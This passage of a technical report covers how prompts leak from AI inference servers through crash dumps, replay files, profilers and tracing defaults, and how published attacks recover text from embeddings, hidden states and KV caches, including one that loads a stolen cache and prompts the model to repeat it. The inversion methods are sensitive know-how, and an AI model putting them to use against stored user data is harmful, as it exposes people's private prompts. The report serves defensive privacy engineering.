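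Kaichao You found that these ordinary dumps contained little useful debugging information, so the operator would be taking a privacy risk for little benefit. NVIDIA offers a flag that prevents the abort, but he advises against it because the server might keep running with corrupted data. It is safer to set Linux's core-file limit to zero and separately check any crash-handling program that receives dumps directly, since the limit may not apply to it.

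Environment variables set before NVIDIA's software loads permanently override the settings in a program's code. An engineer who can edit the server's launch settings could therefore turn full dumps back on, even if the server's code specifies small ones.

NVIDIA has a setting, off by default, that lets someone request a dump from a running program that hasn't crashed. Kaichao You's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes using it on a server that has hung. Another setting stops the GPU at the moment of an error and waits for a debugger, with all of its memory intact.

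Kaichao You advises against enabling GPU dumps in production because the extra checks slow the GPU down. He recommends turning them on only after engineers can reproduce the fault reliably. If they can reproduce it on a test machine with invented prompts, the dump need not contain any user's data. For faults that appear only under real traffic, NVIDIA has an option that logs the error details without writing a dump file.

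### Requests saved for replay

Reading a core dump takes some skill. Some inference servers can also save requests to a file after a crash so that engineers can replay them.

SGLang saves recent requests to a file when it crashes if the operator has named a folder for crash files. An earlier version of its *Observability* guide describes a file containing every request from the five minutes before the crash. A server that handles 20 requests a second would save 6,000 of them. The newer documentation lists recently completed requests held in a buffer, plus those still in progress. The file also includes the command that started the server, which could expose an access key if the operator included one in the command.

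The same option turns on GPU core dumps by default, so an operator who wants only the replay file may get both. SGLang can also save requests during normal operation, writing a new file after every 100.

vLLM's developers made a different choice for their crash log. It describes the batch that was running, but they removed the prompts and token lists to keep sensitive data out of production logs. An engineer can still see how many requests the batch contained and how long each one was. She can't replay them, so a fault that depends on the exact input will be harder to find.

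### Profilers that record timings and profilers that record values

A typical profiler records timings and the shapes of the tensors involved in GPU work. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is the list of its dimensions. The profiler's output contains neither the prompt nor the numbers computed from it, so operators can share it much more freely than a dump.

A profiler trace can still reveal a little about a request. When the model processes the insurer's second call, one of the recorded dimensions may be 1,702, the number of tokens in the prompt. On a busy server, this length is usually mixed in with those of other requests, but at four in the morning the insurer's request may be the only one. Timings can also show that the server reused cached work, which means someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Function names may reveal which customer's version of a model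 was running.

Other tools record a program's values as it runs. An engineer might add code that saves tensors at each layer to find where a calculation goes wrong, or install an error reporter that captures the local variables of any function that fails. If the function that handles a request fails, those variables include the prompt. These tools need the same protection as a memory dump, even if their vendors sell them as performance monitors.

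Permission to run a profiler can be a bigger risk than the profiler's output. Some profilers work from outside the process, reading its memory many times a second to see which function is running. Linux gives them the same access as a debugger, so an engineer with permission to run such a profiler could use a different program to read everything else in that memory.

An operator can avoid this by having the server profile itself, as vLLM can when someone enables its profiler endpoints. A safe proxy could also run the profiler and return only the timings.

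### The Storm-0558 signing key

The best-known case involving a crash dump is a theft from Microsoft, though the popular account of it is wrong. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators linked to the Chinese government, read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It got in by forging sign-in tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

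Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published on 6 September 2023, describes how the group probably obtained the key. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a dump. The software should have removed the key from the dump, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the exact timing of events) left it in. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and credential scans missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

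Microsoft said it had no logs showing the theft, because it had not kept them long enough, but called theft from a crash dump "the most probable mechanism". It had never found a dump with the key in it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US government and industry experts, reports that Microsoft realised soon after publishing its post that the account was inaccurate. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans.

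In its correction, Microsoft also said that the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the dump contained the key. It had earlier described moving dumps to the corporate network as standard practice, but now said it had meant only that no rule prohibited this at the time.

Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was made and that the attacker had a quantum computer. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

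The case is therefore not evidence that a crash dump leaked a signing key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis remained that operational errors let key material leave the secure environment, and that the intruders used an engineer's account to reach it in a debugging environment. That is plausible, but Microsoft has published no direct evidence for it.

The missing logs offer a firmer lesson for AI service operators. Without a record of who created, copied and deleted each dump, an operator may be unable to tell, two years later, whether a dump was the source of a leak. Microsoft now prohibits staff from removing crash dumps of this kind from production.

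## Recovering text from embeddings, hidden states and KV caches

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) warns that a company that stores only embeddings, perhaps to comply with a data-minimization policy, may be storing recoverable text. The paper describes the belief that embeddings are unreadable as a common assumption. An operator that shares this belief may let every engineer view vectors, even if it keeps prompts out of its traces and restricts access to its memory dumps.

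Researchers have recovered text from embeddings, hidden states and KV caches. In each case the attacker needed something besides the vectors:

| Data | Number of vectors | Who usually holds it | What else an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One per passage | The company that built the application | Use of the same embedding model, or some texts paired with their vectors |
| Hidden states | One per token at each layer | The company that runs the model | The model's weights |
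| KV cache | Several keys and values per token at each layer | The company that runs the model | The model's weights, or those of a close relative |

An outsider who steals a retrieval store may struggle to get what else is needed to recover the text, but an engineer inside the company usually has it already. The insurer's engineers know which embedding model the company uses and have a key for it, and the provider's engineers work on machines that hold the weights. A full GPU dump can contain both the cache and the weights in one file.

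### Embeddings

Because an embedding model can't be run backwards, an attacker with a stolen vector can instead search for a text whose vector matches it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) turned this search into a practical attack called vec2text. If φ is the embedding model and *e* is the stolen vector, the attacker wants the text *x* that maximises cos(φ(*x*), *e*). The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and equals 1 when they are identical.

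Trying every possible text would take forever, so the attacker trains two small language models on millions of texts paired with their vectors. Public text will do, because the attacker can send it to the embedding model and collect the results. The attack then runs in a loop:

1. One model makes a rough guess at the text from the stolen vector.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its vector.
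3. The other model takes the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the guess's vector stops getting closer to the stolen one.

Most of the attack's accuracy comes from the corrections. Morris and colleagues tested it on 32-token passages with GTR-base, an open embedding model. The initial guess was never exactly right, but after 50 rounds of correction the attack recovered 41 per cent of the passages word for word. Keeping several candidate texts at each round and continuing with the closest raised this to 92 per cent. Longer passages were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, the attack recovered 61 per cent of 32-token passages exactly but only 8 per cent of passages averaging 81 tokens.

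An attack can expose sensitive details even when it doesn't recover the whole text exactly. Morris and colleagues also ran the attack on the first 32 tokens of hospital notes, into which other researchers had inserted fake patient names. It recovered 26 per cent of these excerpts exactly, but 89 per cent of the full names. Some of the incorrect names were close, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

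*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work using the published attack models and got 94 per cent on the 32-token passages and 8 per cent on the longer ones, so the main results held. It recovered less than the original paper reported on several kinds of text that the attack models had not seen in training, possibly because it used different versions of the models and larger samples.

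They also found that the attack works poorly on text lengths it was not trained for. The original attack model for short OpenAI embeddings was unavailable, so they used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 5 per cent of 32-token passages exactly, compared with 61 per cent in the original results. An attacker would therefore do better to train on texts about as long as the ones they hope to read.

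Seputis and colleagues then tested whether their attacks could recover passwords, which people sometimes paste into prompts. The attack on GTR-base recovered none, while the attack on OpenAI embeddings recovered 36 per cent of easy passwords such as "mafia4", 22 per cent of medium ones and 4 per cent of hard ones.

#### Newer commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to two newer commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and compared them with GTR-base. They took 800 samples from each of five kinds of text, all between 60 and 80 characters long, and allowed at most five rounds of correction. The table gives the percentage that matched the original, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

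| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The health-related instructions were prompts that people might type into a chatbot, not medical records. Many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to reconstruct. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test the attack models without the vector, so they can't tell how much of the reconstruction came from the vector and how much from the models' ability to predict ordinary English. A model trained on many such questions can predict the opening but would rarely predict the right disease, so the vector probably contributed a good deal to the exact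 matches.

These percentages come from one attack and one training run, and Elaasar and Lopes say they are not an upper limit. Their attack followed a single candidate for five rounds. In the 2023 tests, following several candidates for 50 rounds more than doubled exact recovery. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure how often names, numbers or other sensitive details survived in the inexact reconstructions.

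Training the attack for text-embedding-3-small took only about 62 hours on five GPUs, and anyone can buy access to that embedding model. The member's question "Does my plan cover a new insulin pump if I have type 1 diabetes?" is 64 characters long, which is within the range tested. If the agent framework stores the embeddings of recent searches, they probably reveal more than the embeddings of her consultant's letter.

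The letter is longer, and retrieval stores usually split documents into chunks and embed each one separately. On passages of about 125 tokens, Morris and colleagues' reconstructions scored between 51 and 65 out of 100 on a measure of how many words they shared with the original. Seputis and colleagues' reconstructions scored between 36 and 44 on passages of similar length from four collections. Someone inverting the letter's chunks would therefore probably recover many of its words, but in garbled sentences. Smaller chunks would make the reconstruction more accurate.

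#### Attacks with less access

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares six published inversion attacks. Two need no training, only the stolen vector and the ability to send texts to the embedding model. Another works without access to the model if the attacker has a small set of leaked texts and their vectors. A retrieval store often holds such a set, because it keeps each passage with its vector so that the agent can read the search results.

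Keeping the name of the embedding model secret doesn't help much either. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model behind a search system from the documents it returned. They tested 13 open models on a public document collection. When the system returned three documents per query, each of 11 random strings was enough to identify the model. The attack assumes that the right model is on the attacker's list and that the attacker can search the same documents, as would be possible with an insurer's published policies.

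Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed both requirements. Their attacker has a large collection of vectors from an unknown model, but no matching texts and no access to that model. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate these vectors into the space of a model the attacker has, relying on different embedding models arranging meanings in similar ways. The attacker can then compare the translated vectors with the vectors for words such as the names of diseases.

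The quality of the translations varies between pairs of models. Using hospital records, Jha and colleagues measured how often the correct record, out of about 8,000, was the closest match to a translated vector. The rate was 100 per cent for some pairs and 1 per cent for another. The method reveals topics and attributes more reliably than exact wording. It also needs many vectors to learn from, and the main experiments used a million from each model. A thief might get that many by copying a whole database, but not by copying a few rows.

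A curious engineer who has the embedding model can embed a phrase such as "HIV test result" and see which members' vectors are closest. This is simpler than reconstructing text because it is an ordinary search of the retrieval store and requires no attack software.

### Hidden states

Hidden states give an attacker more information than an embedding, which compresses a whole passage into one vector. Most disappear almost immediately, but they become a lasting risk when an engineer saves them for debugging or a system sends them between machines.

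*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that these vectors lose no information about the prompt. A function is injective if two different inputs never produce the same output. The paper showed that, in the standard design of language model, different prompts practically never produce the same hidden state, even if one looks only at the last token. Researchers had often assumed that they could, because many steps inside the model discard information when considered alone.

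The proof takes two different prompts, *s* and *s′*, and considers the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(*s*; θ) − r(*s′*; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. The model's operations are real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so h is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two prompts don't collide. They then show that ordinary training cannot move randomly chosen starting weights into the set where h is zero.

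The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which real computers don't use, so the paper also reports a search for collisions in real models. The search compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs for each model, and found none. Reducing the weights to four bits each did not cause any either.

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits the hidden states, but an attacker still has to find it. The search is manageable because a language model reads from left to right, so the hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. An attacker with the weights and all the hidden states from one layer can therefore recover the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates for the first token until the model produces the leaked state, then keeping that token and moving on to the next.

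Recovering a prompt of *T* tokens one token at a time takes at most *T* × *V* trials, where *V* is the vocabulary size, whereas testing every possible prompt would take *V* to the power *T*. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a 10-token prompt, that is 320,000 trials instead of about 10⁴⁵. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, also decides which tokens to try first by using the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would change the output. On a version of Mistral 7B, it tried about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary, or roughly 60 tokens, for each position.

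SIPIT recovered every token in all its tests. Recovering a 10-token prompt from Llama 3.1 8B took an average of about nine minutes on one GPU. At that rate, the 1,702-token input to the insurer's second model call would take around 26 hours, probably longer because each trial processes more text. This is practical for reading one person's prompts, though slow for reading everyone's.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last hidden state, a single vector, identifies the whole prompt, but they left an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector alone for future work.

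Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied where such attacks fail. Their method starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token and adjusts it until the model's hidden state approaches the leaked one. It then looks up the nearest real tokens and tests them. On GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, it recovered 66.9 per cent of 10-token prompts exactly. With twice as many adjustment steps and five times as many candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5 per cent.

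SIPIT recovered the same kind of prompts perfectly, in a small fraction of the time the slower method took. The slower method most often failed on "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose vectors are close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so a partly recovered prompt is likely to contain the words its author would most want to hide.

The attacker can also check whether the recovery worked without seeing the original text, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting states with the leaked ones. In the tests, the mismatch differed by about ten orders of magnitude between correct and incorrect recoveries. Słowikowski and Majewski tested only one small model, with short English prompts and no defences, so their percentages are weak evidence about a large production model. The check should still work on such a model, because it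 relies only on the attacker having the same model.

### KV caches

A KV cache outlasts the hidden states the model calculated it from. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow in the Cache* that busy services also move caches from the GPU to ordinary memory or shared storage, usually without encryption. They tested three attacks, all of which assume the attacker has the cache and the model's weights.

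The inversion attack recovers a layer's input *x* from its value vector *v*. Each layer computes *v* = *xW*, where *W* is a fixed matrix. If *W* is square and invertible, the attacker can calculate *x* = *vW*⁻¹. At the first layer, *x* is the token's entry in the model's embedding table, so the attacker can look up the token. In deeper layers, *x* mixes information from many tokens and no longer matches an entry in the table.

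This worked almost perfectly on LLaMA-7B, an older model, but it fails on many modern ones because they save memory by storing shorter keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, *x* has 4,096 numbers but the value vector has only 1,024 (8 KV heads of 128 numbers each), which gives the attacker 1,024 equations for 4,096 unknowns. Adding the key vector brings the total to only 2,048 equations, so many different inputs satisfy them.

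But few of those inputs are real tokens, and the collision attack exploits this. Like SIPIT, it rebuilds the prompt from left to right by trying candidate tokens. The attacker runs each one through her own copy of the model and measures the distance between the resulting cache entry and the stolen one. The distances for wrong tokens cluster around an average, while the distance for the right token is unusually small. She starts with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability and stops when she finds an unusually small distance. The attack works with the cache from any single layer.

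In the injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content" and lets the model answer. This requires the cache from every layer, but only one run of the model.

Luo and colleagues scored each reconstruction by its similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated text scores below about 0.1. The table shows results for a stronger version of the collision attack, in which the attacker first runs her own prompts to learn what a match looks like. An engineer with server access could easily do that.

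| Model under attack | Inversion, first layer | Collision, range over three layers | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.23 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using the original model's weights | 0.08 | 0.26–0.89 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, using LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.07 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.09 |

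Llama 3.2 1B is an exception to the rule about modern models, and Luo and colleagues attribute this to the shape of its matrices. The last two rows matter more for access decisions. If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps its own weights secret, an attacker can still recover text with the public weights, because they are often close enough to the secret ones. An attacker who has only the weights of an unrelated model can't recover any text, even if the two models have similar names.

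### Noise, scrambling and encryption

Adding a little random noise to each embedding appears to make text harder to recover with little loss of search quality. When Morris and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the vector, search quality fell by about 2 per cent, while the attack's score fell to 13 per cent of its previous level. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern.

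The attacker in that test did not account for the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined why vec2text fails here and found a way around it. The stolen vector contains noise, and the system adds fresh noise each time the attacker embeds a guess. Vec2text uses the difference between the two vectors to improve its guess, and that difference contains the noise from both. For a vector with 768 numbers, the combined noise has a length of about 0.39, a large fraction of the vector's own length of 1. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks until mostly noise is left.

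They clean both vectors before comparing them, using a small network trained to remove the noise. They have no clean vectors to train it on, so they use Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a statistical result that lets an attacker who knows the amount of noise estimate the network's average error from noisy vectors alone. The attacker can measure the noise by embedding the same sentence about ten times and seeing how much the results vary.

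Wang and colleagues measured the results with BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 to 100. Vec2text scored 19 on noisy GTR-base embeddings, even after training on noisy vectors. With the cleaning step it scored 49, compared with 63 without noise. Doubling the noise reduced the score only to 40. On medical exam questions, which were not in its training data, the attack scored 49 out of a possible 67. The evaluation covered texts of up to 32 tokens, so noise may still protect longer passages, but those were already harder to recover without noise.

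Rounding each number in the vector to eight bits may have the same weakness. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding cut the attack's BLEU score on one collection from 59 to 19 and barely affected search. But they used attack models trained on unrounded vectors, and an attacker who trained on rounded ones might do better. Multiplying the vectors by a secret number is weaker still, because, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out, the attacker can rescale them to a standard length.

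Noise works even less well on KV caches. Luo and colleagues added enough to Llama 3.2 1B's cache to reduce its score on a reading test from 0.46 to 0.26, and the stronger collision attack still scored at least 0.97. They proposed scrambling the cache instead, with a scheme called KV-Cloak:

K′ = S P (K + A) M

K contains the keys for a block of tokens, and A is a secret mask. P shuffles the tokens within the block into a new random order each time. S and M are secret matrices that mix the numbers. The server has S, A and M, so it can undo the scrambling without losing accuracy. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders, which Luo and colleagues expected to stop an attacker from working out the secrets. All their attacks failed against this scheme.

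KV-Cloak, a defense for KV caches, was presented at a security conference in February 2026. In November, *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) described an attack that defeats it. Across eleven models and 3,000 real chat prompts, the attack recovered every token, but not the order. It then searched for the most plausible order, which produced texts very close in meaning to the originals. The attack also worked on caches from a live vLLM server. The paper proposes a replacement, VeilKV, which other researchers have had little time to test.

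Standard encryption has a much longer record. Luo and colleagues rejected it as too slow after measuring about 3 seconds per gigabyte for AES, the most widely used cipher, and 15 milliseconds for KV-Cloak. At those rates, the insurer's 239 MB cache would take 0.7 seconds with AES and 4 milliseconds with KV-Cloak. However, they ran AES in unoptimised code without parallel processing. Ordinary server processors have built-in AES instructions and can encrypt a gigabyte in well under a second. OpenAI's retention terms refer to encrypted key and value tensors on local storage, so at least one large provider seems to find the delay acceptable.

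As with prompts, encryption doesn't protect a KV cache while an ordinary server is using it, so an engineer with a debugger can still read it. The same is true of a retrieval store that decrypts its embeddings to search them. An operator that relies on encryption therefore has to control who can use the key and who can attach a debugger to the process.

### Matching access to the source text

Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings access controls and retention periods suited to their source text. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend the same level of protection for hidden states. The evidence supports extending this to KV caches and adopting a general rule that derived data gets the same protection as its source text.

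Under this rule, an engineer who needs approval to read a member's letter also needs approval to export its embeddings, and a folder of saved hidden states is treated like a folder of prompts. The embeddings of a published policy booklet need no more protection than the booklet. The rule also covers deletion, so when the member asks the insurer to erase her letter, the clerk has to delete its vectors too. The earlier count of thirteen copies did not include those vectors.

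Nikolaou and colleagues think the law should treat hidden states the same way. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights don't contain personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this argument concerns what a model retains from training and doesn't apply to the hidden states it computes from a user's prompt.

The rule is too strict for some derived data. An engineer looking for a numerical fault may need only the largest value at each layer, or a count of invalid numbers. Such summaries reveal very little about the prompt, particularly if they cover a whole batch. Someone investigating a bad search result can often work from document IDs and relevance scores. These are safe enough to show if the engineer can't also run her own searches, since otherwise she could use the scores to test guesses about a member.

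An exception based only on the weakness of current attacks is harder to justify. The embedding of a long passage, or the last hidden state of a long prompt, is difficult to turn back into text today, so an operator could reasonably let an engineer view one under lighter rules during an incident. Letting her keep a copy is riskier, because she could wait for a better attack. The noise defence failed after three years, and KV-Cloak failed after nine months.

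## Keeping content capture and debug interfaces off by default

An operator can avoid many of these problems by never recording the text. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a tracing system that ran on virtually every Google server and followed requests through the programs that handled them. Dapper recorded the name of each call from one program to another and how long it took, but not the payload, which is the data the programs sent each other.

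Google gave up some useful information by not recording payloads, which might have explained why certain requests were slow. But payloads could also contain things that other employees had no right to see, and Sigelman and colleagues included performance engineers among those employees. Developers who needed more information could add a line of code to attach their own notes to a span.

This exception could let a lot of text into traces. The paper's sample code for such a note records whether a request was in the cache and also copies the request itself into the trace. Dapper limited the total size of the notes on each span, but developers could put anything in them.

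Like Dapper, OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default, but developers can choose to record it on spans or store it separately and reference it from the spans. Its conventions list storage costs and regulation as reasons for caution. They also list the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data, which only separate storage meets.

The upload hook used for separate storage receives the messages before the instrumentation writes them to the span, so an operator can also use it to remove a member's name or delete a message. Operators can instead upload the text from the collector, but then the application has to put it on the spans first. OpenTelemetry has not yet settled on a common way to record the reference to the stored text, so an engineer may have to learn a different way to find it in each system.

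### What current tools record by default

Library developers don't have to follow OpenTelemetry's default. Kleinman and Gazit's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* documents a package from the tracing company Traceloop. The package has OpenTelemetry in its name but logs prompts, completions and embeddings unless the operator turns this off. An operator might overlook the embeddings, but attackers can often recover text from them.

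OpenAI's Agents SDK, a Python library for building agents, also includes model and tool inputs and outputs in its traces by default. AI SDK's *Telemetry* describes a JavaScript library from Vercel, a web-hosting company, that records the inputs and outputs of every supported call once a developer registers a tracing integration. Sentry's *OpenAI Agents* covers an add-on to an error-monitoring product. Mistral's *Data redaction* describes a filter that cleans traces before they leave the machine.

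| Software | Text recorded by default | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM request logs | None | `--enable-log-requests`, plus the DEBUG log level for prompt text |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model and tool inputs and outputs | `trace_include_sensitive_data` |
| AI SDK, with an integration registered | Inputs and outputs | `recordInputs` and `recordOutputs` |
| Sentry for Python, before version 3.0 | None | `send_default_pii` or `data_collection` |
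| Sentry for Python, version 3.0 onwards | Model and tool inputs and outputs, and tool definitions | `data_collection` |
| Traceloop's package | Prompts, completions and embeddings | `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` |
| Mistral | Prompts, responses, tool arguments and results, after redaction | The redaction mode |

Sentry and vLLM have changed their defaults in opposite directions. Older versions of Sentry's Python library treated prompts and outputs as personal data and left them out by default, but version 3.0 includes them. Sentry's add-on also turns on automatically when OpenAI's Agents SDK is installed. If the insurer already used Sentry for tracing, a routine upgrade could start sending members' questions to Sentry without anyone changing a setting.

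An earlier version of vLLM logged every request by default, with no limit on how much of the prompt it printed, unless the operator passed `--disable-log-requests`. The developers later turned request logging off by default. Around version 0.10.2, a user asked in the forum thread *No Received request after vllm v0.10.2* where the log lines had gone. In vLLM 0.17, turning request logging on records only request IDs and parameters at the ordinary log level.

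Companies that sell tracing have a commercial reason to record text, since operators often can't diagnose a bad answer from a trace without it. An operator should therefore set every content option explicitly, even when the current default is already what it wants, and check the options again at each upgrade.

### Where an operator can enforce "off"

vLLM's debugging endpoints show how much depends on where the operator enforces the rule. An endpoint is an address on a server that accepts a particular kind of request. vLLM's *Security* lists which ones exist under which settings, and which require the server's API key:

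| Endpoints | When they exist | API key required? |
|---|---|---|
| Those under `/v1`, `/v2` and `/inference`, such as `/v1/chat/completions` | Mostly in normal use | Yes |
| `/invocations`, `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/update_weights` | In normal use, on servers that generate text | No |
| `/start_profile`, `/stop_profile` | When the operator enables profiling with `--profiler-config` | No |
| `/server_info`, `/reset_prefix_cache`, `/collective_rpc` | When the operator sets `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` | No |

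Anyone who can reach an unprotected vLLM server can run the model through `/invocations` or pause it for everyone else, even if the operator has set an API key. In development mode, they can also use `/collective_rpc` to run arbitrary methods on the engine. This could well let them read prompts, since the GPU workers hold the current batch's token lists. vLLM's developers advise operators never to enable the development or profiler endpoints in production.

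A setting is the weakest control because anyone who can edit the server's environment can add `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE`, and code can sometimes override the operator's choice. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an operator can set an environment variable that keeps content out of traces, but a developer can turn content capture back on by writing `trace_include_sensitive_data=True` in the application. Vercel's library has no application-wide switch, so developers have to disable telemetry in every call to turn it off completely. Leaving out the global integration still lets some other listeners receive data.

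Programs also tend to ignore environment variables whose names they don't recognise. A user in the forum thread *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes* set `VLLM_LOG_LEVEL=DEBUG` to see prompts in the logs, but none appeared. The documented name is `VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL`, which may explain the problem, although the forum's automated assistant repeated the wrong name in its answer. An operator who misspelt a variable meant to keep prompts out of the logs would get no warning either.

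**A launch flag** is a somewhat stronger safeguard. Reviewers can see it in the command that starts the server, and a server will usually refuse to start if it doesn't recognise a flag. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. vLLM arguments reference* describes a template that fixes one logging flag in the container's start-up command, so an administrator must replace the whole command to restore those logs. Red Hat, which sells a supported version of vLLM, did this to stop health checks from flooding the access logs, but an operator could protect a privacy flag the same way.

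**A network rule** still works when someone has started the server with the wrong flags. A firewall that filters only by port can't block the debugging endpoints without also blocking the public API, because they share a port. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, a server that sits in front of vLLM and forwards only the paths on its list. The provider's proxy could forward `/v1/chat/completions` and block `/collective_rpc`. The firewall must also block direct connections to vLLM from other machines, or an intruder inside the network could bypass the proxy. vLLM's optional gRPC interface needs its own rule, since it uses a separate port and requires no credentials.

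**A deployment policy** acts before the server starts. On Kubernetes, an admission controller can reject a pod that enables development mode, profiling or request logging. This stops both careless and malicious engineers, as long as they can't edit the policy. The controller must check every place where vLLM accepts options, including the file named with `--config`. If it checks only the command line, it will miss request logging enabled in that file. Approving complete configurations is safer than listing forbidden flags, because the list goes out of date whenever vLLM's developers add or rename a flag.

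**Leaving the feature out of the build** is the strongest of these controls. If the server has no code for `/collective_rpc`, no setting can enable it. Apple did this when it removed general-purpose logging from its AI servers. But anyone who can release a new build can put the feature back, so the operator also has to control who can release builds.

vLLM loads no endpoint plugins unless the operator names them, but a named plugin can register an existing path such as `/v1/chat/completions` and take over its requests. It could then copy every prompt, even if the rest of the build was configured carefully. vLLM doesn't check for conflicting paths, so the main defence is reviewing the plugin's code before installing it.

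Stronger controls make emergency access slower. An engineer can change an environment variable and restart a server in minutes, while a new build may take hours. Either change clears the server's memory. An operator could leave `/collective_rpc` out of production builds, since few incidents would call for it, and keep the profiler behind a deployment policy that allows temporary, approved exceptions.

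### How "off" fails

Scale AI's llm-engine, an open-source system for hosting models, has a "sensitive log mode" for customers who don't want it to log prompts and responses. In this mode, llm-engine started vLLM with `--disable-log-requests`. But vLLM's developers replaced that flag with `--enable-log-requests` and later removed the old one, so servers in sensitive log mode began crashing at start-up.

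In March 2026, lilyz-ai, a Scale developer, proposed two fixes. The first would have kept request logging off by translating the old flag, `--disable-log-requests`, into `--no-enable-log-requests`. The second, *fix(vllm): accept --disable-log-requests as no-op for vLLM 0.17+ compat* (lilyz-ai, 2026), would accept the old flag but ignore it. Greptile, an automated code reviewer, warned that the second fix might leave logging on for customers who relied on it being off for privacy.

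Neither fix had been merged by May 2026. The first would probably have done no immediate harm, because vLLM no longer logged requests by default. But sensitive log mode would have stopped working, and customers would have lost their protection if the default changed again or someone turned request logging on elsewhere.

The same removal crashed Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models across many machines, and jdebache (2025) fixed it by switching to the new option. A server that receives an unknown privacy flag should refuse to start, because although a crash interrupts service, it also forces someone to look at the setting. Old instructions make it more likely that someone will use a flag the server no longer recognizes. About eight months before the Dynamo crash, *Adjust docs to add disable-log-requests* (Hamda, 2025) proposed adding the old flag to the vLLM documentation at GitLab,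 a code-hosting company.

A setting may also cover less than its name implies. A user of OpenAI's Agents SDK, panilya, reported in *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools* that turning off sensitive data in traces did not hide the system prompt, input or output of an agent that another agent was using as a tool. The inner agent probably started its own run with the default settings. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but an operator that uses agents as tools should test its own version.

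Another user of the same SDK had turned off tracing and set two more variables to keep model and tool data out of logs. According to the forum post *Sensitive data in logs*, the traces disappeared but the text still appeared in the Logs section of OpenAI's dashboard. Those two variables probably control only the logs the SDK writes on the customer's machine, while the dashboard shows what OpenAI stores. The insurer would face the same problem, because its tracing settings don't control what its provider stores.

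Settings changed during an incident can outlast it. If an engineer forgets to turn content capture off again, the assistant still works normally, so nobody has a reason to check the tracing settings, and every member's questions keep going into the trace store. The deployment system should give such changes an expiry time and then restore the approved configuration automatically. A nightly comparison of the approved and running configurations would catch changes made outside that system.

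### Testing with a marked string

An operator can check whether "off" works by sending the system a string that occurs nowhere else and searching for it in every place that might store text:

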